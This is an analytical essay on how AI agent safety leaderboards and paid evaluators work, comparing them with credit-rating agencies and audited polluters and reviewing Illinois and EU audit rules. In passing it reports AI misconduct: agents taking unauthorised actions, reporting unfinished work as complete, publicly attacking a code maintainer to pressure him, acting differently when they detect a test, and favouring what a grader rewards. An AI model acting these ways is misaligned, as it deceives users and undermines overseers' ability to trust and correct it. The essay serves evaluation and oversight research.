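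The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to report a lost database than a renamed file. But if the same share applied to Sol's 30 unauthorised actions, one would be severe. A model expected to have one severe failure would have none more than a third of the time by chance alone, so the index can't rank 27 models on counts this small.

Even if a model had no severe failures in 3,300 sessions, its true rate could be as high as about one in 1,100. That is the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is roughly three divided by the number of sessions. If a model with that rate handled every session at Arena's June traffic, it would cause more than 100 severe failures a week. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million sessions without a severe failure.

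The most serious incidents can be rarer still. After finding one, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found four serious incidents, or about one in 120 million transcripts, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. A random sample of office work would almost certainly contain no such incidents, even if it were a thousand times larger than Arena's, because ordinary users don't set up situations like those evaluations.

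Some severe cases also don't fit the categories well. Anthropic describes an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. An index could count this as one unauthorised action, just as it would count an unwanted change to a file.

### Arena's ranking of dangerous requests

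An evaluator can find more failures by testing for them than by waiting for them to occur. On 3 December Arena published its first agent safety ranking, which measures how often models help with requests they ought to refuse. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* ("Arena's first agent safety ranking", 2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the method. Arena selected 735 requests involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasion of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request to 15 open-weight models five times, in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with no internet connection. Other models then judged whether the agent had actually helped.

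On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The differences were large:

| Model | Complied, share of runs | Complied at least once in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 3.6% | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 8.4% | |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (MiniMax) | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of 15 models | 15% | 28.8% |

Each model had 3,675 runs, but the five runs of each request are not independent evidence. Even if each set of five counted as one run, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points for Inkling's rate and about two for Kimi's, so the gap of nearly five points between them is probably real. Arena has enough failures here to rank many of the models properly, but it has too few for unauthorised actions.

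Nobody argued with the models, so the rise from 15% to 28.8% mostly reflects having more attempts, although 凤凰网 presents it as defences wearing down when someone keeps asking. The higher figure would be higher still if the chance of complying were the same on every run, whatever the request. A model with a constant 44.2% chance would comply at least once in five runs for 95% of requests. MiniMax's model did so for 68.3%, so it refused almost a third of the requests all five times. A safety team at MiniMax could learn a lot from the requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes helped with.

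The five-run figure is more relevant to misuse, since someone who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which the test doesn't cover. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how a model responds to an ordinary user's bad request than to what a determined criminal could get from it.

The models helped with fraud more often (18.9% of runs) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). When a model began by using a tool, it went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% when it began with a written reply. Forcing models to write first might reduce compliance, but these figures don't prove it, because a model that is going to comply has more reason to start with a tool. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after taking an action, which an evaluator that read only the final message would have missed.

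A buyer should rule out two explanations other than safety for a low compliance rate. The model may refuse too much, including legitimate work by security staff; a model that refused everything would come first in this ranking. It may also try to help and fail, since the judges looked at whether it had actually helped. Weak ability may partly explain the winner's result, because Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, apparently an older related model, ranked 68th of 69 in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026). But Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th there and also had a low compliance rate, so a model doesn't have to be weak at coding to do well in the safety ranking.

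Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models the same way. Until it does, buyers can't use the results to judge whether Kimi is safer than Claude or GPT.

### Rankings that measure something narrower

The Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis mainly measures ability, though it sounds like a safety ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it on 25 September with an alliance of NVIDIA, IBM, the web-hosting company Vercel and the start-up Collinear AI. The index combines three benchmarks, described as "partner-contributed and open", that test how well agents find and fix software vulnerabilities.

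Companies that defend real systems are a sensible source of tests because they know which flaws matter. But NVIDIA and IBM also train models. If a partner's own model appears in the ranking, the partner may have seen the questions, or known roughly what they would cover, before other developers. Open tests reduce that advantage because every developer can study them, but developers can also train on them. Artificial Analysis named its partners at launch, so readers could at least see the conflict. Readers did not have that information about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath when it launched.

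A high score on this index should reassure a company that wants an agent to repair its software, but it doesn't show that the agent will stay within its permissions. Attackers also have to find a flaw before they can exploit it, so the highest-scoring model may need the strictest controls.

Scale AI's adversarial robustness leaderboard is closer to what most people mean by safety. It tests whether a model gives harmful answers to cleverly phrased requests. Scale AI included simple requests, invented stories and appeals to authority, and had its writers use slang, memes and indirect cultural references. Most prompts were short or of medium length. They are useful for judging a chatbot but a poor guide to how an agent handles a hostile instruction on the fiftieth web page it reads. Meta's 49% stake in Scale is another reason to prefer prompts that no developer could have obtained.

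Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, instead invited people to attack agents and counted the successful attacks. In the 2025 results on its *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking succeeded in 1,636 of 112,513 chats, or 1.45%, compared with 1.61% for the same model without extended thinking. With so many chats, that difference is larger than chance would explain if the chats were independent, but they probably weren't, because an attacker who finds a trick will use it again. The published counts still let readers check the rates and see that the rate for OpenAI's o3, based on 14,724 chats, is less certain than those of the models ranked near it.

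MLCommons, an industry consortium that includes AI developers and chip makers, takes the more cautious approach of grading chatbots instead of ranking them. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, tests a chatbot with thousands of hidden prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and awards one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the five grades depend on how the chatbot's share of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system. Grades suit this kind of evidence better than ranks, since two chatbots with almost the same results usually get the same grade. However, the companies taking the test also help to write its rules, and could agree on a standard that all of them can easily meet.

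Some safety rankings have non-commercial publishers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs models through six tests of risky behaviour and averages the results into a Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. CAIS doesn't rely on selling evaluations to developers, but its index, like any commercial one, still depends on how much weight each test gets.

### When a safety score measures ability

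A model's safety score can rise just because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general ability, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A developer could therefore present ordinary progress as progress in safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". But more capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, a test of unethical behaviour in text-based games.

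The Alignment Index differs from Arena's rankings of ability. GPT-6.1 Sol led it but was 13th in the Coding Index on 22 November, when Claude Opus 5.5 was second. On the broader measure in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, Opus scored 20.35% and Sol 13.72%. But two models are too few to rule out a connection between ability and alignment across all 27. Arena also found that alignment improved from one generation of models to the next, as it would if ability partly determined alignment scores.

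Deceptive completion in particular mixes the two. An agent can only hide a failure if it has failed, so the rate is the share of jobs it fails to finish multiplied by the share of those failures that it hides. Take two invented models:

| | Jobs left unfinished | Unfinished jobs reported as complete | Deceptive completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Model B | 30% | 8% | 2.4% |

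A has the better score because it fails less often, but B is much more likely to report its failures. A buyer may reasonably prefer A for routine work, but B is safer for a difficult job that either model will probably fail. Arena could separate ability from honesty by publishing the middle column, though it would first need a reliable way to tell which jobs were unfinished.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, later separated honesty from accuracy for simple statements. It first established what a model would answer under neutral conditions, then pressured the model to say something else and counted contradictions as lies. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This is among the better safety rankings Scale has helped to produce, because a model can't improve its honesty score just by knowing more facts.

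### What developers do with a safety ranking

The best argument for a commercial safety ranking is that it compares rival developers under the same conditions. Developers also study their own models, often in more depth. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers look for bad behaviour. But each developer chooses its own tests and definitions. A third party with its own users can give rival models similar work within weeks of a release.

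Real use also exposes failures that nobody would think to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 Thinking learned to use its search tool as a calculator. When OpenAI replayed the openings of real public chats with the model, this behavior appeared at about the same rate as among actual users. Arena has a steady supply of such conversations, which few academic evaluators have.

Rankings also put some commercial pressure on developers. Within a day of Arena's December release, 凤凰网 named MiniMax's model as the least strict of the 15. A company that wants to sell agents to banks would want to avoid that kind of headline, and might spend more on safety training before its next release. There is no evidence yet that a developer has done so because of Arena.

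The same pressure can improve a model's score without improving its behaviour. Training a model on what a leaderboard measures can raise its rank considerably. In October Arena reported that it had trained FLUX.2-dev, an image model, with rewards based partly on 5 million Arena votes, and that the model had risen to second place on the live image leaderboard. A developer could similarly train a model using a detector of deceptive completion. The model might raise its rank by learning to finish its work or admit when it hasn't, but it might also do so by learning to describe unfinished work in phrases that the detector doesn't flag.

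Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results, may encourage models to favor whatever their grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more. Finished products may not do the same, since they also go through safety training, but the result is a reason to worry about a score that depends on an automatic judge if a developer can discover what that judge rewards.

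Arena's other agent rankings may reward the behaviour that the Alignment Index penalises, because they count a user's approval and praise as signs of success. A user who reads "all tests pass" is likely to click approve, and may find out later that the agent never ran the tests. A developer that trains only for those rankings would have a reason to tolerate some overselling. By publishing the Alignment Index next to them, Arena gives developers a reason to fix the overselling, provided buyers look at both.

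Private testing can also make a model look safer than it is, because developers can choose which results to publish. If a developer could test 27 identical variants on 3,300 sessions each and publish only the best result, a true unauthorised-action rate of 0.89% would typically appear as about 0.56%. If the variants really differ, a customer would want the developer to choose the one with the fewest failures, as long as the judge correctly identifies which failures are real.

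Models may also recognise a test. In the funding announcement quoted by IT之家, Arena argued for its own approach by saying that fixed benchmarks stop working once models discover they are taking one. Sessions with real users avoid much of this problem because the work is genuine. Arena's offline sandbox for dangerous requests is easier to recognise as a test, since an agent that tries to reach the internet will find that it can't. Even with careful simulations, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its models recognised the simulated deployments in subtler ways.

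Models might also be able to recognize when they are running in Agent Mode. Every session runs on Arena's site with Arena's tools, so a developer that has seen enough sessions could train a model to be especially careful there. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this. A buyer can partly guard against it by running the same kind of task with its own tools and comparing the failure rates, though it would take hundreds of sessions to notice even a doubling of a 2% rate.

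A model can also mistake a real system for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach real systems. A model that is careful in situations it treats as real may still do damage when it thinks a real system is part of an exercise, and a ranking built from ordinary users' work gives it almost no opportunity to make that mistake.

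## Terms on which a paid evaluator could be trusted with safety

Credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors also judge the companies that pay them. Economists have measured how the payments affected those judgements, and in one case ran an experiment to test a remedy. Much of this evidence applies to AI safety rankings, although a bond default or a factory's emissions are easier to observe than an AI agent's dishonesty.

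### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that sell bonds instead of the investors who buy them. Its rival S&P made the same switch in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses the gap between the two switches to compare the agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds.

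While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. That reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if fees influenced the agency.

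*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same episode more favourably. It finds that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, and predicted them sooner. Their more optimistic ratings were also followed by higher profits. One explanation is that a company tells more to an agency it has hired. Both accounts could be partly right, since an agency could learn more from its customers and still grade them a little generously.

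AI evaluation has the same trade-off. A developer that hires an evaluator may let it see unreleased versions of its models and internal records that no outsider could get. Banning all payment from developers might therefore make safety evaluations less accurate.

Charging the readers instead would create other conflicts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors tended to favour results that suited their clients' holdings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. A company that has built its products on one AI model would similarly welcome a good safety score for that model, so an evaluator funded by subscriptions would also face pressure.

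### How shopping for ratings works

A rating can be too high even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled issuers that collect several unbiased ratings and publish the best, much as developers can with private variants on Arena. The issuer gains more from this selection when the ratings are noisier, so safety scores based on a few dozen failures are especially vulnerable to it.

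Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, added the possibility that the agency lies. In their model, the agency sets a fee, examines an investment and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand this arrangement, but "trusting" investors take any published rating at face value. If the investment later defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied, and an agency that lied loses its future profits.

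No issuer would pay for a bad rating, so an agency that finds a bad investment earns its fee only by calling it good. Suppose the agency's analysis is right with probability e, a bad investment defaults with probability p, and the agency's reputation is worth R. A lie comes to light with probability e × p, so lying pays when

fee > e × p × R

If e is 80%, p is 10% and R is $100 million, the agency will lie for any fee above $8 million. If only one bad investment in 100 defaults, it will lie for any fee above $800,000. This is worrying for AI safety because severe failures are rare and a developer may be able to keep one private. The formula also explains why Bolton and colleagues expect more inflated ratings in a boom, when defaults are rarer and more investors are trusting.

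Competition between rating agencies doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of all investments are good and each agency is honest but right only 80% of the time. With one agency, 80% of the investments rated good are good. With two independent agencies, 96% of good investments and 36% of bad ones get at least one good rating. If issuers hide the bad ratings, only 73% of the investments with a good rating are good. Bolton and colleagues found that when issuers could shop for ratings, one honest agency served the market better than two, though two honest agencies were still better than one that inflated its ratings.

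Developers can choose which leaderboards to cite in a launch announcement. If five equally good models compete on four independent leaderboards, each model has a 59% chance of coming first on at least one (1 − 0.8⁴). On average, about three of the five developers could truthfully advertise a first place.

The comparison with credit ratings fails in one important respect, because a bond issuer could block publication of a bad rating by refusing to pay for it, whereas Arena and Artificial Analysis publish scores for public models whether or not the developer likes them. Arena also calculates its text scores from votes, so an analyst can't simply move a favoured model up. Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings applies much better to private tests of unreleased AI models and to safety indexes where the evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure.

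In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three largest credit rating agencies to agree to charge issuers before doing the analysis. According to Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agencies' reason to lie but still lets issuers hide bad ratings, so the researchers would also make publication automatic. Even then, an agency that has already been paid can save money by doing careless work, so their third proposal is oversight of the agencies' methods.

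### What happened when auditors no longer depended on the plants

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of similar reforms in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator.

The existing rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, much less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

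The experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities and lasted two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and changed the terms of their audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
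- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old terms, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just under it. The new terms cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at the same time reported more truthfully for the plants under the new terms, so the improvement came from the terms and not just from hiring better auditors.

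About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new scheme, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

This is better evidence than the bond studies because the researchers assigned the terms at random. But they changed all the terms at once, so the experiment can't show, for example, whether random assignment would work without the repeat checks. The experiment also didn't test whether plants would accept a levy, because the money came from funds raised for the study.

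A developer that picks and pays its own safety evaluator is much like a Gujarati plant under the old terms. Plants had the audit dates in advance and could run cleaner on those days, much as a model may behave better when it detects a test. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that punished violations. AI has few qualified safety evaluators and no agreed limit on deceptive completions, and the response to a bad result comes mostly from customers rather than a regulator. Better terms should make AI safety reports more honest, but they are less certain to make the models safer without a penalty for bad results.

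### Eight terms and their costs

An evaluator could register every test before running it, recording the developer, the version of the test, the number of variants and the planned number of runs. It would publish the result when the model is released, or after a fixed delay if the developer drops the model. The developer then couldn't hide a bad result by withdrawing a variant, or extend a test until the score looked better. Because registration might warn competitors of a launch, the evaluator could publish the number of tests immediately and the names later. A more serious risk is that a detailed report of a safety failure can show people how to cause it, so the public record could give the failure rate but leave out the successful attack.

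A cap on private tests would reduce how much developers could benefit from luck. If a developer could choose only the better of two identical variants, a true unauthorised-action rate of 0.89% would typically look like 0.80%, a much smaller distortion than with 27 variants. Developers could reasonably object that a safety rule shouldn't discourage safety testing. To address this, the evaluator could allow unlimited practice on one set of tasks and only one attempt at a second, hidden set that produces the published score. It would then have to pay for two sets of tasks and replace the hidden one regularly.

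Under pooled payment, developers would contribute to a fund in proportion to their size, and the fund's manager would pay evaluators a fixed fee, so an evaluator's income would not depend on satisfying any one developer. The manager would have to set a fee that covers proper work, since the low audit fees in Gujarat paid for little real measurement. The largest developers would supply most of the money and might jointly press for a cheap, lenient test.

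The fund's manager could also assign evaluators, which would stop developers from looking for a lenient one. Random assignment works well when there are dozens of interchangeable auditors, but here it might give a biology test to a team with no biologists, or expose a developer's secrets to an evaluator whose biggest customer is that developer's rival. The manager could draw only from evaluators accredited for that kind of test and let the developer reject one for a stated reason. Changing evaluators would still lose some of what the previous one had learned about the developer's systems.

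Repeat checks need a second organisation that, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, doesn't compete for the developers' business. Checking a random fifth of evaluations would add about a fifth to the cost of testing. If an evaluator favoured the same customer in ten evaluations, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one of them was checked. Arena can't ask its users to repeat their work, but a second team could judge the stored sessions again without seeing the models' names. That team could also rerun Arena's sandbox tests of dangerous requests. Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing real sessions, and removing personal details from thousands of them would be slow.

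An evaluator also needs a contractual right to publish. The developer could have, say, 30 days to remove trade secrets and security details, but couldn't change or block a finding. Some developers would refuse access on those terms. The ARC Prize Foundation gave up testing Claude Fable 5 rather than relax its own rule on keeping prompts, which shows that an evaluator can survive a refusal. An evaluator that ranks models needs only equal access to each one, so it can insist on the right to publish. But an evaluator investigating one developer's training methods depends on that developer's cooperation, and could lose the most useful evidence by insisting on a strict publication clause.

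Disclosing financial ties is the easiest of these terms to meet. The evaluator would list its investors' holdings in developers and the share of its income that comes from each developer. The amounts matter because S&P's ratings rose where its fees were probably higher. Customers may not want competitors to know how much they spend, but the evaluator could report broad bands, such as under 5% or over 20% of its income. However, disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and busy buyers may never read it.

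The most expensive term would forbid evaluators from selling improvement services to the developers they judge. American law restricts the other services that company auditors and rating agencies may sell to those they assess, as Duflo and colleagues note. A similar rule would threaten much of Arena's income. The best objection is that a safety evaluator should tell a developer about a dangerous fault, but it could do so for free and on the same terms for everyone. It shouldn't sell feedback from the users whose sessions determine the safety score, because customers could then train their models specifically for the test.

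### How specialist safety evaluators work

Several organisations already test safety without running a commercial leaderboard. They differ mainly in who funds them and how much the developer controls:

| Organisation | Payment | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Donations, plus free model access and computing credits from developers | By agreement, sometimes before release | Normally METR's decision, with at least one exception |
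| Apollo Research | Donations and paid work for companies | By agreement, often before release | In its own papers and in developers' reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public money | Voluntary agreements with developers | The institute's decision, within those agreements |
| AVERI | Non-profit funding | Proposes deep access for auditors | Publishes its own research |

METR has a policy of not charging developers for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition that METR said had not applied to its other published reports. Readers can therefore allow for OpenAI's influence, but they can't see what, if anything, the company removed.

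Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or users, has published some unwelcome findings. It advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic printed that advice in its own report on the model in May 2025. By then Anthropic had a newer version to release, so publishing the advice did it less harm than it might have. Apollo has also done valuable research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, but a strict ban on improvement services would stop Apollo from ranking OpenAI's models afterwards.

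The UK institute doesn't need developers' money, but it does need their consent for early access to models. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour, so they showed what leading models could do but couldn't help a buyer choose between them. Later that year, it published a report with its American counterpart that named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A publicly funded evaluator can also come under pressure from a government that wants to attract AI companies.

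The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how to audit AI developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants third-party audits to become "effective and universal". Its main proposal is a set of four "AI Assurance Levels", which Brundage and 47 co-authors set out in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. The levels run from a time-limited audit at level 1 to continuous checks designed to withstand deception at level 4.

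An AVERI audit would test a developer's safety and security claims using deep but secure access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* says it would cover the whole organisation as well as its released products, including how staff use models internally, how the company protects its systems and how it makes safety decisions. A leaderboard covers almost none of this. A developer could have the best-behaved model on Arena and still let a far riskier one run unsupervised inside the company.

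The proposal recommends level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes that level as similar to the outside tests developers already commission, with limited access. Making level 1 universal would help at developers that commission little outside testing, but would change less at the largest ones. Higher levels would give more confidence, but they need more qualified auditors, and developers would have to trust those auditors with their most valuable secrets.

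Developers accept outside testing more readily when it supplements their own testing than when it replaces it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of leading developers, says outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. This is partly right, because a company's own staff can test a model every day of its development. But internal testing can't give a buyer an independent reason to believe the company. The group's report doesn't cover general performance evaluations, which are most of what leaderboard firms do.

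### What Illinois requires

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

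California and New York require less. Developers there must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment". A developer that uses very little outside testing could presumably comply by saying so.

Under the Illinois rules on independence, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models and must explain in its report how it manages conflicts of interest. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted ones, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require it to read them on site.

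Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This resembles the automatic publication that Bolton and colleagues recommend. But the developer makes the redactions, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

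The law leaves out the parts of the Gujarat reform that kept auditors independent of the plants. The developer still picks the auditor, and no second organisation repeats a sample of the work. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could win more business, even though no single fee depends on the result. A developer that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Even the larger fine is at most 0.6% of revenue for any company the rule covers, so publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

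The audit also covers less than a buyer might assume. It checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on managing and reporting catastrophic risk, including whether it has implemented its own safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An agent that regularly deletes one customer's files would fall outside this definition. So a company could pass the audit with a weak framework and an agent that often lies about its work.

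### What the EU Code requires

In Europe, the relevant document is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter's chairs describe the Code as a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

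Developers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test their models. Kris Yotam's wiki page on the code lists two exemptions: the developer can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption saves money on minor updates, but the comparison depends partly on benchmark results, so a benchmark could help excuse a model from outside testing. A developer that can choose among benchmarks would have a reason to pick one that makes its model look similarly safe.

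The second exemption rewards developers for not looking very hard for an evaluator. The European think tank interface proposed allowing it only after a developer had searched for four weeks and found nobody suitable. It also wanted the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators. Accreditation would make it harder for developers to reject a critical evaluator as unqualified, and new evaluators would know what standard they had to meet. But it would give the AI Office considerable power over which critics get access.

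The Code's evaluators test the model, while the auditor under the Illinois law examines the company's compliance and internal controls. Both rules call for independence, but neither requires pooled payment or random assignment.

### Whether a leaderboard firm would qualify

Arena and Artificial Analysis would need staff with different experience to carry out an Illinois audit, because running model tests doesn't qualify a firm to inspect cybersecurity, incident reports or the authority of senior safety staff. The two companies could hire or contract people with that experience, or supply test results to a firm that already has it.

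Ownership would disqualify some evaluators. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, so Scale couldn't audit Meta. The text wouldn't clearly stop Scale from auditing OpenAI, even though Meta, its largest shareholder, competes with OpenAI. It also doesn't cover an investor that owns shares in both the auditor and the developer, as Lightspeed does with Arena and Anthropic, because neither company owns part of the other.

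Arena's sales to developers are a harder case because the law allows a developer to pay for its own audit and doesn't define "financial interest". If the phrase covers only ownership and similar stakes, Arena could sell OpenAI millions of dollars of private testing and also audit the company. Under a stricter reading, those sales might disqualify Arena. The state could settle the question by limiting how much other work an auditor may do for the same developer.

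The Code's requirement for model tests is closer to what both firms do. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on competing models, and Arena can compare agents doing real work. But the Code concerns severe risks, and neither an office-work benchmark nor a count of minor unauthorised edits measures those well. A firm that earned most of its income from developers would also have to show that it was independent of the developer whose model it was testing. Either firm could more plausibly provide part of an evaluation than all of it.

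Judged by the eight terms, neither firm is yet in a position to act as a trusted safety evaluator:

| Term | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish or register every result | Partly: publishes scores for public models, but keeps those of unreleased variants private | Partly: publishes its index results, but also runs private tests for developers |
| Cap private tests | No: allows several variants if it has capacity | No published cap |
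| Use pooled or third-party payment | No: charges customers, including developers, by use | Partly: earns subscription income, but also sells work to developers |
| Keep the developer from choosing the evaluator | Partly: tests public models, but developers choose to submit unreleased ones | Partly: chooses public models itself, but needs developers' consent for early access |
| Arrange independent repeat checks | No regular programme; outsiders can recalculate scores from released votes | No regular programme; the firm checks endpoints through anonymous accounts |
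| Keep the right to publish | Yes for public models, no for private tests | Yes for the index, as far as its published terms show |
| Disclose stakes | Partly: names investors and some customers, but gave no list of investors' stakes in developers | Partly: seed investors are known, but the split of its income isn't |
| Sell no improvement services to developers | No: sells detailed feedback on their models | No: sells private testing and custom benchmarks |

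Arena could register its safety tests and disclose its investors' stakes within weeks, at little cost. It could also let a university rejudge a random fifth of the sessions behind the Alignment Index. Giving up sales to developers would be much harder, but Arena could move the safety ranking into a separate organisation with its own staff and pooled funding. That organisation could buy anonymised sessions from Arena at a fixed price, choose its own judges and publish without approval from Arena's sales team. It would still depend on Arena for its data, so it would need a long contract that Arena couldn't cancel after an embarrassing result.
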